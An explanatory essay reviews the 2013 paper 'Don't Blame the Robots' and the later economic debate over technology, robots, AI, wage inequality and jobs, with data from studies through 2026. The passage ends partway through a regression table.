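# "Don't Blame the Robots" and the debate over AI, jobs and inequality

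## What did "Don't Blame the Robots" argue?

*Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), by the economists John Schmitt, Heidi Shierholz and Lawrence Mishel, is a working paper on why wages in the United States have grown more unequal since the late 1970s. Many economists held that technology was the main cause, either because computers had made educated workers more valuable or because they had taken over the work of people in the middle of the pay scale. Schmitt, Shierholz and Mishel compared the leading versions of that explanation with US wage and employment data and concluded that none fit the data. Mishel was then president of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank that focuses on the pay and conditions of low- and middle-wage workers, and Shierholz was an economist there. Schmitt worked at another think tank, the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), which issued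 the paper jointly with EPI.

Mishel and Josh Bivens of EPI extended the argument to robots and joblessness in 2017, and EPI later applied it to AI. The 2013 paper concerns only whether technology caused past inequality. That question is easily confused with two others: whether AI is displacing workers now (taking over their particular jobs or tasks), and whether much more capable AI would.

### The theories

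Economists call the general idea skill-biased technological change, meaning technological change that raises employers' demand for more-skilled workers relative to less-skilled ones. "Technology" here means the way firms produce goods and services, including how they organize work. A better phone counts only if making it or using it on the job changes the skills employers want. Economists classify cheap communication that lets a firm move production abroad as globalization instead.

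The early version, which Daron Acemoglu and David Autor of MIT call the "canonical model", has two kinds of labor, college and non-college. Technology keeps raising the demand for college labor, education keeps raising the supply, and the pay gap depends on which moves faster. In its usual statistical form:

log (college wage ÷ non-college wage) = a + b × time − c × log (college labor ÷ non-college labor)

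The time trend is a proxy for technology. Researchers often don't measure technology directly, so b is whatever steady growth in demand fits the data after allowing for supply.

By the 2000s this model had serious problems, as Acemoglu and Autor themselves pointed out. It predicted a much faster rise in the college premium after about 1992 than occurred. It could not easily explain why real wages for less-educated US workers had fallen over long periods. And because it had only two groups of workers, it could not explain why inequality in the bottom half of the wage scale stopped moving with inequality in the top half. Economists measure the bottom half with the 50/10 gap, between the median wage and the wage at the 10th percentile, and the top half with the 90/50 gap, between the wage at the 90th percentile and the median. Both widened in the 1980s. After about 1987 the 90/50 gap kept growing,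 while the 50/10 gap levelled off and then narrowed somewhat.

Autor, Acemoglu and several co-authors therefore developed the tasks framework, in which technology takes over particular tasks and so changes demand for the occupations and workers that perform them. Computers are good at routine tasks, such as much clerical and production-line work. They help managers, lawyers and doctors with non-routine thinking, and they have little effect on cleaning or food preparation. Because most routine jobs pay middle wages, computerization should cause job polarization, in which the employment share of middle-wage occupations shrinks while the shares of high-wage and low-wage occupations grow.

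In this framework, computers affect inequality by changing the demand for tasks. That changes how many people work in each occupation, which changes what each occupation pays and, in turn, the overall spread of wages. Schmitt, Shierholz and Mishel complained that the framework's supporters had mostly shown that employment and wages both polarized in the 1990s, without checking the steps in between.

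### Timing, and the missing U

"Don't Blame the Robots" argued that the timing of occupational change doesn't match the rise in wage inequality. Middle-wage occupations (sales, clerical, production and manual work) fell from 65.7% of US employment in 1959 to 60.6% in 1979 and 48.0% in 2007, according to the paper's figures, which come from Acemoglu and Autor. High-wage occupations (managers, professionals and technicians) rose from 20.9% to 25.2% to 34.0% over the same years. Other census data show the same pattern back to 1950, but wage inequality began rising sharply only at the end of the 1970s. Schmitt (2013) wrote on CEPR's blog that it is hard to blame an occupational trend that hadn't changed for a change in inequality.

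Middle-wage occupations' share of employment fell by 2.2 percentage points in the 1960s, 2.9 in the 1970s, 4.4 in the 1980s and 4.7 in the 1990s. The decline therefore sped up at about the time inequality began to rise, which weakens the timing argument a little. The argument is stronger for the bottom half of the wage scale. Among women, the median wage rose from 1.47 times the 10th-percentile wage in 1979 to 1.91 times in 1988, after which the gap stopped widening. Employment shares changed smoothly through those years, so they are unlikely to explain why the gap widened quickly and then stopped.

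The theory fit the 2000s less well. Researchers usually rank occupations by their initial average wage and plot how each one's share of employment changed, so that polarization appears as a U. For 2000–2007 there is no U, either in Autor's own charts or in the Current Population Survey, the government household survey that Schmitt, Shierholz and Mishel used. Low-wage occupations gained share, while shares in the upper part of the ranking were flat, although the broad group of managers, professionals and technicians edged up from 33.0% of employment in 1999 to 34.0% in 2007. With no extra demand at the top, the 90/50 gap should have held roughly steady, but it grew by nearly 0.6% a year, about as fast as in the 1990s.

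The U shape is weak even in earlier decades. The variation in the fitted curve is 21% of the variation in the underlying data for 1979–1989, 17% for 1989–2000 and 4% for 2000–2007. The results also depend heavily on how researchers match occupation codes across years. The survey adopted new codes in 2003, and that change accounts for 1.0 point of an apparent 2.3-point rise in the employment share of low-wage service jobs between 2000 and 2007. Alexandru Lefter and Benjamin Sand had raised the same problem in *Job Polarization in the U.S.* (2011), which found that the 1990s no longer looked more polarized than the 1980s once they made the codes consistent.

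### Employment growth and pay

If computers raise the demand for an occupation, its pay should rise along with its employment. To test this, the three authors sorted occupations into 100 groups by wage and regressed each group's wage growth on its employment growth. Employment growth accounted for about 1% of the variation in wage growth in each of the three periods. Changes in occupational pay accounted for 12% of the variation in wage growth across the overall wage distribution in the 1980s and under 3% after that.

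"Don't Blame the Robots" gave special attention to service occupations such as cleaning, child care and food preparation, because Autor and David Dorn had argued that they were the main driver of polarization at the bottom. Between 1995 and 2000, real hourly pay in these jobs rose 15.2%, while their share of hours worked barely moved, from 11.4% to 11.5%. Between 2000 and 2007, the share climbed to 12.6% and pay fell 6.2%. If rising demand had driven both, pay and the share of hours should have risen together. The paper argued that low unemployment and the minimum-wage increases of 1996 and 1997 were at least as plausible an explanation for the late-1990s pay gains.

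Low-wage work as a whole did not expand either. The occupations that made up roughly the lowest-paid fifth in 1979 held 21.1% of employment that year, 19.7% in 1999 and 20.0% in 2007. EPI's press release, *Technological Change and Occupational Trends Do Not Explain Wage Inequality*, also stressed this stability. Service jobs in this group grew, but other low-paid jobs shrank by more.

However, the 1% figure does not prove that demand didn't matter. Rising demand raises both pay and employment, while an influx of workers raises employment and lowers pay. If these happen at the same time, the correlation between pay and employment can vanish even though demand is having an effect.

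### Inequality inside occupations

The remaining test in "Don't Blame the Robots" concerns whether the added inequality lay between occupations or within them. In an invented example, two cooks earn $10 and $14 an hour, and two accountants earn $26 and $30. The average wage is $20, and the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is 68. Of this, 64 lies between the occupations, whose averages of $12 and $28 are each $8 from the overall average. The other 4 lies within them, since each worker earns $2 more or less than the average for their occupation.

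Some years later the cooks earn $8 and $16 and the accountants earn $22 and $38. The variance is now 121, with 81 between occupations and 40 within them. So 36 of the 53-point increase, about two-thirds, arose among people with the same job title. There are still two cooks and two accountants, so employment counts would not show the increase.

Schmitt, Shierholz and Mishel did this using the logarithm of hourly wages across more than 250 occupations, controlling for age, region, marital status, race and ethnicity. The table shows the share of each period's increase in wage variance explained by differences between occupations.

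| Period | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1979–1989 | 47.3% | 53.4% |
| 1989–2000 | 32.7% | 6.0% |
| 2000–2007 | 17.0% | 9.9% |

"Don't Blame the Robots" concluded that the vast majority of the increase in inequality took place within occupations. That is a fair description of the years after 1989, but in the 1980s, when inequality rose fastest, occupations explained about half of the increase. Over the whole period from 1979 to 2007, they explained between a third and two-fifths for both sexes. Some of the remainder reflects age and other demographic differences. After removing these differences and holding the makeup of the workforce constant, the paper found that 25.5% of the rise among men was left within groups in 1989–2000, and 55.9% in 2000–2007. For women, the share was about 55% in both periods. The within-occupation result is real and large, but its size depends a good deal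 on the decade and the method.

A deeper problem with using the test against the technology explanation for inequality is that it treats each occupation as a fixed set of tasks, although tasks can change while the job title stays the same. In *The evolving U.S. occupational structure*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017) built a record of job tasks from help-wanted ads published between 1960 and 2000. They found that changes within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline of routine work as movement between occupations. Equitable Growth's column on the research, *New data on the changing U.S. occupational structure*, gives the example of nursing, where new equipment and new ways of keeping patient records transformed the job. If some nurses gained more from such changes than others, technology would widen pay gaps within nursing, but the 2013 test would count that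 as inequality the tasks framework can't explain.

### Replies and later evidence

Dylan Matthews criticized the paper at the *Washington Post*'s Wonkblog. By Schmitt's account, Matthews concentrated on its treatment of the 1990s, the decade that best fits the polarization story. Schmitt replied in *Job polarization in the 2000s?*, a CEPR blog post that EPI republished, that the most recent decade mattered more for current policy. Between 2000 and 2007, real wages grew 2.6% at the 10th percentile, 2.5% at the median and 7.6% at the 90th percentile, although low-wage occupations were the ones gaining employment. Schmitt granted that wages in the 1990s had moved roughly as the framework predicts, but questioned the employment data. Shierholz examined those doubts in *Are the job polarization data robust?*, starting with how well the curve for the 1990s fits.

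Schmitt also suggested that a framework that fails for the 2000s is probably unhelpful for earlier decades. That doesn't necessarily follow, because computers could have replaced a lot of clerical work in one decade and less in the next.

Autor then conceded some points. In a 2014 paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, which Mishel discussed in *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States In 2000s*, Autor found no relative employment growth in the top fifth of occupations between 1999 and 2007, and only a modest recovery by 2012. Autor still held that computerization had contributed strongly to the polarization of employment, but did not generally expect wages to polarize too "except in tight labor markets." Part of the reason is that most people can do most low-wage jobs, so workers who lose middle-wage jobs move into them and hold pay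 down, even as employment there grows.

Mishel replied that this left most of the inequality, the part within occupations, unexplained. Mishel also argued that it did not readily explain why pay in low-wage occupations grew about as fast as pay in middle-wage occupations in the 1980s, much faster in the 1990s and much more slowly in the 2000s. Both are good points. But Mishel also credited Autor with two much blunter sentences, including that occupational employment trends "do not drive wage patterns or wage inequality." Both sentences match headings in the 2013 paper word for word, so they are not good evidence of what Autor conceded.

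Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn made the most direct later check in *Is Employment Polarization Informative About Wage Inequality, and Is Employment Really Polarizing?* (2019). They first sorted individual workers, regardless of occupation, into bands of real hourly pay with fixed thresholds. Since 1973 the share of workers in the middle had fallen, the share in the top band had risen strongly, and the share in the bottom band had fallen slightly. Workers had generally moved up, whereas polarization would require growth at the bottom too. Hunt and Nunn then looked at occupations and found that the low-wage share trended up only from 2002 to 2012, after inequality had already been rising for two decades. They traced its apparent earlier growth to changes in the occupation codes. They concluded that computerization and automation cannot explain both rising wage inequality and occupational polarization,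 though their timing argument leaves open that technology contributed to one of the two.

### What the authors left open

Schmitt, Shierholz and Mishel rejected two particular models, but they wrote that "technology may be a factor in widening wage inequality", in which case a different model would be needed to explain its effect. They also credited technology with much of the long shift from blue-collar and clerical jobs to professional ones, and thought workers' rising education had roughly kept pace with that shift. Their preferred explanations for inequality were weaker unions, an eroded minimum wage, deregulation, globalization and high unemployment. They had argued for these elsewhere and did not test them in this paper, so the failure of the tasks framework supports these explanations only indirectly, if at all.

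"Don't Blame the Robots" makes no forecast about AI. Its wage tests stop in 2007, and the theory it tests assumes that computers are poor substitutes for managers, lawyers and doctors. EPI's later positions on AI are those of EPI and the people who signed them, and co-writing the 2013 paper does not mean that Schmitt shares them.

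## Does the argument also cover robots and lost jobs?

The tests in "Don't Blame the Robots" concern the spread of pay among people who have jobs. They can't show whether machines reduce the total number of jobs, since an economy can have very unequal wages and almost no unemployment. Mishel and Bivens addressed joblessness in May 2017 in the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, subtitled "There is no evidence that automation leads to joblessness or inequality."

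They mostly repeated the 2013 results on inequality, but they needed new evidence on joblessness across the whole economy. They pointed out that the United States had automated for decades without a continuous rise in unemployment, and that the unemployment rate had fallen from 10% in late 2009 to under 5% in 2017. They also argued that automation had recently slowed. They accepted that machines had displaced workers in particular occupations and industries.

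Mishel and Bivens were responding to a new study of industrial robots by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University. The *New York Times* had reported it as evidence that automation was a bigger long-term threat to blue-collar jobs than trade.

### Robots in local labor markets

In *Robots and Jobs* (2017), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US commuting zones (areas that approximate local labor markets) between 1990 and 2007. Their data counted robots by industry rather than by zone, so they had to estimate each zone's exposure. For each industry, they multiplied the national increase in robot use by the industry's earlier share of local employment, and added up the results. Car makers used 39% of all industrial robots, so a zone with many car workers had high exposure.

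Robots might have gone to struggling industries that would have cut jobs anyway. To account for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots through the same industries in other advanced economies to predict US adoption. They also checked that the zones most exposed to robots were not already on a different path between 1970 and 1990, and controlled for imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and the decline of routine jobs.

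The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that this lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.37 percentage points and wages by 0.73% in a zone with average exposure, relative to a zone with no exposure. Their estimate amounts to about 6.2 jobs lost per robot.

This is a difference between places, and it can be a poor guide to the national total. Suppose robots eliminate 100 jobs in a car-making town. Cars become cheaper, households everywhere have more to spend, and a second town of the same size gains 60 jobs. The first town has done worse than the second by 160 jobs, but the country has lost only 40. The difference can also understate the national loss. If the laid-off car workers stop buying things from the second town and it loses 60 jobs, the gap between the towns is 40 and the national loss is 160.

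Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore built a model in which zones trade with each other, so that cheaper goods from one zone raise employment in others. Its results depend on assumptions about how readily buyers switch between products, how much money robots save, and how strongly the supply of labor responds to wages. With their preferred assumptions, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.34 points, or 5.6 jobs per robot. When they counted only the losses in the industries that used the most robots, the figure was 0.18 points, or 3 jobs per robot. These estimates amount to 670,000 and 360,000 jobs lost nationally. *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary from the NBER, the research organization that circulated the paper, gives the national figure of 5.6 as the number of jobs lost in a local labor market.

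### Objections to the national figure

Mishel and Bivens thought the local estimates were good but rejected the national ones. The model assumes the economy was at full employment in both 1990 and 2007, so that aggregate demand (total spending by households, businesses and governments) had no effect on how many people worked. But unemployment was lower in many of the years in between. The model also assumes perfectly competitive labor markets, but if robots displaced workers in heavily unionized industries, this could weaken the unions and lower wages, and some people might then stop looking for work. Mishel and Bivens also objected that the model starts from an economy with practically no robots, which makes it a poor guide to later years, and that it treats the technology and cost of robots as the same everywhere.

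These are good reasons to distrust the 670,000 figure, but they don't show that the true number is lower. Mishel and Bivens acknowledged that it could be higher. If robots shift income from workers to owners, who save more of it, total spending falls and more people lose their jobs. "No evidence" is too strong, because Acemoglu and Restrepo had good evidence that robots reduced employment in the places most exposed to them, though nobody had a reliable national total.

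Mishel and Bivens also argued that the losses were small even if the model was right. Spread over 17 years, 670,000 jobs is about 40,000 a year, or roughly 2% of the jobs that the economy had recently been adding each year. They then compared robots with Chinese imports, using the local estimate for each. Acemoglu and Restrepo had reported in a footnote that Chinese imports lowered the employment rate by about 1 point over the whole period, nearly three times the effect of robots. Those imports rose from 0.25% of GDP in 1990 to 0.85% in 1999 and 2.22% in 2007. About 70% of the growth came in the last eight years, so Mishel and Bivens assigned 0.7 points of the effect to those years:

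- Chinese imports, 1999–2007: 0.7 ÷ 8 = about 0.088 points a year
- Robots, 1990–2007: 0.37 ÷ 17 = about 0.022 points a year

Imports therefore had about four times the annual effect. (The report's note misprints 0.37 as 0.037, but the result is correct.) The estimate for China is shaky because it was statistically significant in only one of the two versions Acemoglu and Restrepo ran. Still, their numbers don't support the claim that robots eliminated more jobs than trade did.

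Total job losses were small partly because there were few robots. Each robot still displaced several workers, and Acemoglu and Restrepo warned that losses would be much larger if robots spread as experts predicted.

Mishel and Bivens also emphasized that Acemoglu and Restrepo had found no similar job losses, and in some cases gains, from other investment in information technology (IT). From this, Mishel and Bivens concluded that automation as a whole had been good for working-class Americans. But IT spending covers tools that help workers as well as software that replaces them, and an average across both can hide the losses from replacement.

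### Had automation slowed down?

Mishel and Bivens found that growth in output per hour of work, and in spending on equipment and software, had slowed. Both should have been growing faster if firms were replacing workers with machines at a growing rate. The table shows average annual growth rates.

| | 1947–1973 | 1973–1995 | 1995–2002 | 2002–2007 | 2007–2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
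| Labor productivity | 3.3% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Capital investment | 3.9% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| IT hardware | 10.6% | 12.9% | 15.6% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| Software | 0.0% | 16.4% | 16.3% | 6.5% | 4.2% |

EPI's case is strongest for the late 1990s, when productivity and IT investment both grew quickly and US workers had their best broad wage growth in a generation.

Mishel and Bivens also measured occupational churn, the share of total employment that shifts between growing and shrinking occupations over a period. If farming falls from 10% of employment to 6% and nursing rises from 2% to 6%, with no other changes, churn is 4%. They used data on 250 occupations from Robert Atkinson and John Wu of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. Churn was between 11.8% and 13.4% in every decade from 1940 to 1980. It fell to about 9% in the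 1980s and 1990s, and to 6.3% in 2000–2010. The rate for 2010–2015 was 6.1% per decade, which Mishel and Bivens calculated by doubling the five-year figure. The decline of farming explains some of the early churn, but even excluding farm jobs, the rate in the 2000s was 45% lower than in 1940–1980.

Low churn is fairly good evidence against mass displacement, because when many workers lose routine jobs, their occupation should usually shrink. But churn, like the 2013 test of inequality within occupations, doesn't capture changes in tasks that leave job titles the same.

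A bigger problem with the productivity evidence is that automation can displace workers while barely raising productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *A task-based approach to inequality*, argued that the automation that hurts workers most is often only "so-so". If a machine does $20 worth of a worker's tasks for $19, the firm has a reason to replace the worker but saves only $1. Slow productivity growth is therefore good evidence against a surge of highly productive machines, but much weaker evidence against displacement.

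### How an economy can replace lost jobs

Small savings matter because savings pay for many of the replacement jobs. For example, an imaginary furniture maker employs 100 workers at $1,000 a week each. They make 1,000 chairs, which sell for $100 each, and wages are the firm's only cost. It then rents robots for $10,000 a week and needs only 80 workers, so its weekly costs fall from $100,000 to $90,000.

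Twenty people have lost their jobs. The robot rental pays for ten people to build and maintain the machines. If the firm cuts its price to $90, its customers save a total of $10,000 a week. If they spend this money on haircuts or restaurant meals, it pays for ten more jobs, and employment returns to its original level. If they buy more chairs instead, some of those jobs are at the furniture maker.

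This only works if somebody spends the savings. If the firm keeps its price at $100 and its owners leave the extra $10,000 in the bank, ten people stay out of work. The government can then raise aggregate demand. The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates to encourage households and businesses to borrow and spend, or Congress can cut taxes or increase government spending. Mishel and Bivens were relying on the government to raise demand when they wrote that policy "can largely ensure" that automation doesn't raise overall unemployment.

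Their main historical example is farming, whose share of the US workforce fell from about 50% in 1880 to 20% in 1940. Cheaper food left households with more money for other things, and employment grew elsewhere.

David Autor and Anna Salomons estimated the size of these effects in 2018. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, gave a very rough reading of one of Autor and Salomons's charts. A 1% rise in a sector's productivity directly reduces employment by about 0.1%. Spending from the extra income adds back almost 0.1%, and cheaper supplies for other industries add almost 0.2%, so total employment rises on these estimates.

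These are average effects of productivity growth, so they may not hold for a technology that mainly replaces workers. Autor and Salomons also found that when labor's share of income fell in one industry, gains in other industries did not make up for it. So employment can recover while workers as a group receive a smaller share of what the economy produces.

EPI's argument is weakest where it depends on government, because policymakers who could maintain demand may not do so. Businesses and governments invest in new work for reasons largely different from those that lead machines to displace workers, so job creation won't necessarily keep up with job losses. The economist Hans Neisser made this point in 1942, arguing that theory alone could not predict which would be greater.

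EPI's view of recent history supports the objection. Bivens and Zipperer wrote that US unemployment had been too high for much of the previous four decades, and they blamed policymakers for it. If they are right, the safeguard has often failed, even without a surge in automation. They also accepted that some displaced workers, particularly older ones, never find another job as good, a loss that overall employment figures don't show.

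### Which workers lost tasks?

The strongest later challenge to EPI concerns wages. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2021; published in *Econometrica* in 2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided US workers into about 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the country. They estimated how many tasks each group had lost to automation, based on which industries its members had worked in, how much of their work was routine, and how far automation had reduced labor's share of income in those industries. They compared these losses with changes in each group's real wages between 1980 and 2016.

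Groups that lost more tasks had much worse wage growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that these losses accounted for 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure. The relationship held when they controlled for changes in firms' market power and for the decline of unions, which is one of EPI's main explanations for inequality.

The 2013 tests don't rule this out, because they tracked occupations, while Acemoglu and Restrepo tracked groups of people. If automation eliminates a machinist's job and the machinist becomes a janitor, Acemoglu and Restrepo count the loss in the machinist's group, whether or not employment across occupations is U-shaped.

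The task framework also offers an answer to EPI's argument that a steady trend can't explain why inequality began to rise in the late 1970s. Even steady automation could start to hurt workers if new tasks became scarce. In their 2022 review, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks for workers roughly balanced the tasks lost to machines in the four decades after the Second World War. From the 1980s, machines displaced workers from tasks rapidly, and there were few new tasks to make up for the loss.

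Mishel and Bivens make the opposing case in *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI). It first appeared in May 2021 as an appendix to another EPI report. Acemoglu and Restrepo circulated their study as a working paper a month later, so it is not a direct reply to them. Much of it deals with the older canonical model of college and non-college labor.

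The evidence since 2000 counts strongly against that model. The gap between the 95th-percentile wage and the median grew by 1.00 log points a year (about 1%) in 2000–2019, up from 0.76 in 1979–2000, while growth in the college wage premium slowed from 1.00 points a year to 0.13. A premium that was barely growing can't explain why the gap at the top widened faster. This evidence is less damaging to the task-displacement study, which compares much narrower groups. But that study's main estimate covers 1980 to 2016 as a whole, and much of the effect could have come before 2000.

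Mishel and Bivens also pointed out that roughly 60% of the increase in wage inequality was among people with the same level of education, and that theories about skill don't explain the very large pay rises for executives and people in finance. Both points limit what the 50% to 70% figure shows about overall inequality, because it measures only differences between groups. If automation explained 60% of the increase between groups, and that increase made up 40% of the total, automation would explain about a quarter of the overall rise in inequality. The real share could be higher, since the 500 groups divide people by more than education.

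The two sides also disagree about how to measure automation. EPI looks at productivity and investment and finds a slowdown, while Acemoglu and Restrepo rely heavily on declines in labor's share of income and find an acceleration. But labor's share could also fall because employers gained more power to set wages below what a fully competitive labor market would require. Controlling for union decline helps, but it can't fully separate the two explanations if automation weakened unions or if weaker unions made it easier for firms to automate. Bivens and Zipperer argued that the dispute depends largely on whether economists assume competitive labor markets or powerful employers. In a competitive model, a large change in relative wages has to come from supply or demand, so technology is an obvious possible cause.

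More recent work has strengthened the case that automation affected relative wages. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) added a measure of new tasks to the analysis of 500 groups. A group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation had a 12% fall in relative wages and an 8.2% fall in hours worked per person. A 10% gain in new tasks raised a group's relative wages by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Together, automation and new tasks accounted for 67% to 84% of the changes in wages between groups and 53% to 68% of the changes in employment. Technologies that simply make skilled workers more productive explained no more than a few percentage points of the wage changes. These results support the 2013 paper's rejection of the older skill-based model but contradict EPI's broader claim that automation had little to do with inequality.

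Like the local robot estimates, these estimates can't settle the question about jobs, because they only compare groups with one another. They leave out any productivity gains that raised wages or employment for everyone, as well as the effects of displaced workers competing for other groups' jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate these effects with a fuller model, which again requires assumptions about how the whole economy adjusts.

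## How does EPI apply the argument to AI, and do current data support it?

EPI set out its view of AI most fully in its March 2024 report on labor market power. In it, Bivens and Zipperer argued that AI, like most new technology, is unlikely to threaten US workers' wages and jobs directly and could raise their living standards. They blamed decades of slow wage growth on employers' power to hold wages below the competitive level. They conceded that AI might turn out differently but saw no evidence of that yet.

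### Competitive markets and employer power

In a competitive model of the labor market, supply and demand set one wage and one level of employment, and an employer who pays less loses its workers to rivals. Large changes in relative pay must therefore come from changes in supply or demand. Bivens and Zipperer complained that researchers often infer a change in demand from wages and graduate numbers, with little direct evidence that technology caused it.

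If employers have power over wages, employment can stay the same at many different wages. Bivens and Zipperer drew on the economist Alan Manning, who stressed that changing jobs is hard because people have to search, rearrange child care, switch health insurance and leave colleagues behind. Suppose a worker's output is worth $30 an hour, another firm would pay $30, and the worker would give up as much as $4 an hour to avoid moving. The employer can pay anything from $26 to $30 without losing the worker. A union or a higher minimum wage could raise pay from $26 to $29 without reducing employment, and losing the union could lower it again, with no change in technology. If AI then raised the worker's output to $33 an hour, competing firms would bid the wage up, but a firm with power over wages could keep much of the gain.

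This model is consistent with EPI's explanation of inequality, but technology could still play a part. The firm in the example will pay at most $30, and if software could do the same work for $20, a union would struggle to hold the wage at $26. Technology can also change how much power employers have. Trucking companies first installed electronic "black boxes" to check that drivers were resting, and some now use them to avoid paying for time when the truck isn't moving. Bivens and Zipperer argued that a strong union would have blocked this, and that the same device could be used to prove drivers deserve pay for hours spent waiting at ports. That is plausible, but the drivers didn't have a strong union, and the device made it easier to pay them less.

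Their international comparison is better evidence that policy matters. Since 2000, the employment rate of people with a high school education but no degree has dropped sharply in the United States. Other large rich economies had similar technology but no comparable drop.

### How much could AI raise productivity?

Bivens and Zipperer also offered a benchmark for the effect of AI on total employment. US productivity grew about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. In the most optimistic projections they cited, AI would add about one percentage point, for a total of 2.5%. US productivity grew at about that rate for decades after the Second World War, and average unemployment was lower then than in recent decades.

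They added that recessions have come from falls in spending, rather than from sudden jumps in what the economy can produce. As the economy entered the last five recessions before the pandemic, GDP growth fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while growth in the economy's capacity slowed by only 0.4 points. Policymakers can also reverse such falls in spending quickly. Unemployment fell from 6.7% in December 2020 to below 4% a year later, after Congress passed two large relief packages.

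The benchmark is good evidence against the claim that an extra point of productivity growth would by itself cause mass joblessness. It is less reassuring about who would benefit. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks for workers roughly matched the tasks lost to machines in the postwar decades, so the same 2.5% productivity growth could be much harder on workers if it came mainly from replacing them. The benchmark also depends on the one-point figure, which forecasters who expect far more capable AI reject.

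### EPI's position in 2026

Two years later, in notes for a May 7, 2026 webinar with Bivens and Zipperer, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) still put its alarm level at "pretty low" and treated AI as one more technological shock until proven otherwise. It distinguished between a net loss of jobs across the economy, short-run movement between occupations, and displaced workers being able to find only worse-paid work.

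They also suggest that some firms are "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, raised the same suspicion in HCAMag's *AI jobs apocalypse?* and suggested looking at which jobs are cut. In her view, cuts caused by AI should fall on specific roles and teams, whereas thinning out a layer of managers is ordinary cost-cutting.

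Bivens and Zipperer wrote in 2024 that few AI-specific labor policies would do much for workers. They preferred stronger unions, better social insurance and sustained low unemployment, and thought unions and employers should negotiate the use of AI workplace by workplace. EPI still puts these first, but it now also supports some measures aimed at AI. It co-led a letter asking Congress to include worker protections in federal AI legislation (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*). The webinar notes also propose a "token tax", a charge on the units of text that AI models process, to slow the use of AI. The tax is hard to reconcile with the view that the technology isn't the problem, although a slower pace might allow time for the broader reforms.

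EPI's latest statement is Mary Beech's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October 2026. Beech recommended making unemployment benefits larger, longer and available to more people. She warned about creating a separate program for people who lose work to AI, because officials would have to decide who qualifies and Congress might not renew it. She also wrote that AI is already affecting workers' rights and livelihoods, a stronger claim than EPI made in 2024.

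### Unemployment, productivity and churn

The economy-wide figures mostly support EPI, since they don't show mass joblessness. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to NCRC's *Black and Hispanic College Graduates Face a Tougher Job Market* (2026). But the labor market was not strong. Employers added only 57,000 jobs that month, and the unemployment rate fell slightly because more than 200,000 unemployed people stopped looking for work.

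Somewhat older figures show no surge in productivity. Bivens and Zipperer report that productivity grew about 1.6% a year in the business cycle that began at the end of 2019, barely faster than in 2007–2019. Their report came out in March 2024, so it doesn't cover any effect AI has had since then. Slow productivity growth wouldn't rule out displacement, because AI, like robots, could replace workers while saving their employers very little.

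The AI boom may also be helping to keep unemployment low. The Economic Policy Institute estimated that data-center construction and consumer spending fueled by the stock boom together made up about half of US growth in 2025. The jobs this spending supports could offset losses that AI causes elsewhere, but many of these jobs would disappear if investment fell.

If AI is wiping out whole occupations, the mix of occupations should change faster. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale tracked that mix for 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and described a broadly stable labor market in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. This is good evidence that AI had not caused a large upheaval by the summer of 2025, but it can't show whether particular groups were losing work within occupations that kept their overall size.

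### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for that kind of loss. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and split them into five groups. AI exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform or assist with.

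Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed groups had 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 in the other groups. The paper reports this as a 19% gap, which doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

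A loss like this barely affects total employment. About 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two exposed groups, so an 11% fall there cut that age group's employment by about 6%. The age group is less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss was under 0.6% of all jobs. Older workers in the same occupations were gaining jobs, so the loss might not show up in any measure of churn that combines all ages within an occupation.

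Young workers fell behind mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, became less common in both exposed and unexposed jobs, and fell no less where exposure was highest. If AI has taken over tasks that firms once gave to new recruits, that is still displacement, but it won't appear in layoff figures. It is also hard to address with EPI's preferred remedy, because people usually need a record of earnings to claim unemployment insurance. Wider eligibility would have to cover people who have never had a job.

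### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's causal effect. Their best evidence that AI is involved comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models, which separate requests that hand a task over to the AI (automation) from those that help a person do it. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation score. The relationship weakened steadily with age, and requests that helped people had no similar association with job losses. Interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

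The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms that ADP has tracked since 2018. The approximate 95% ranges are based on the paper's standard errors.

| Factors controlled for | Difference in growth (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
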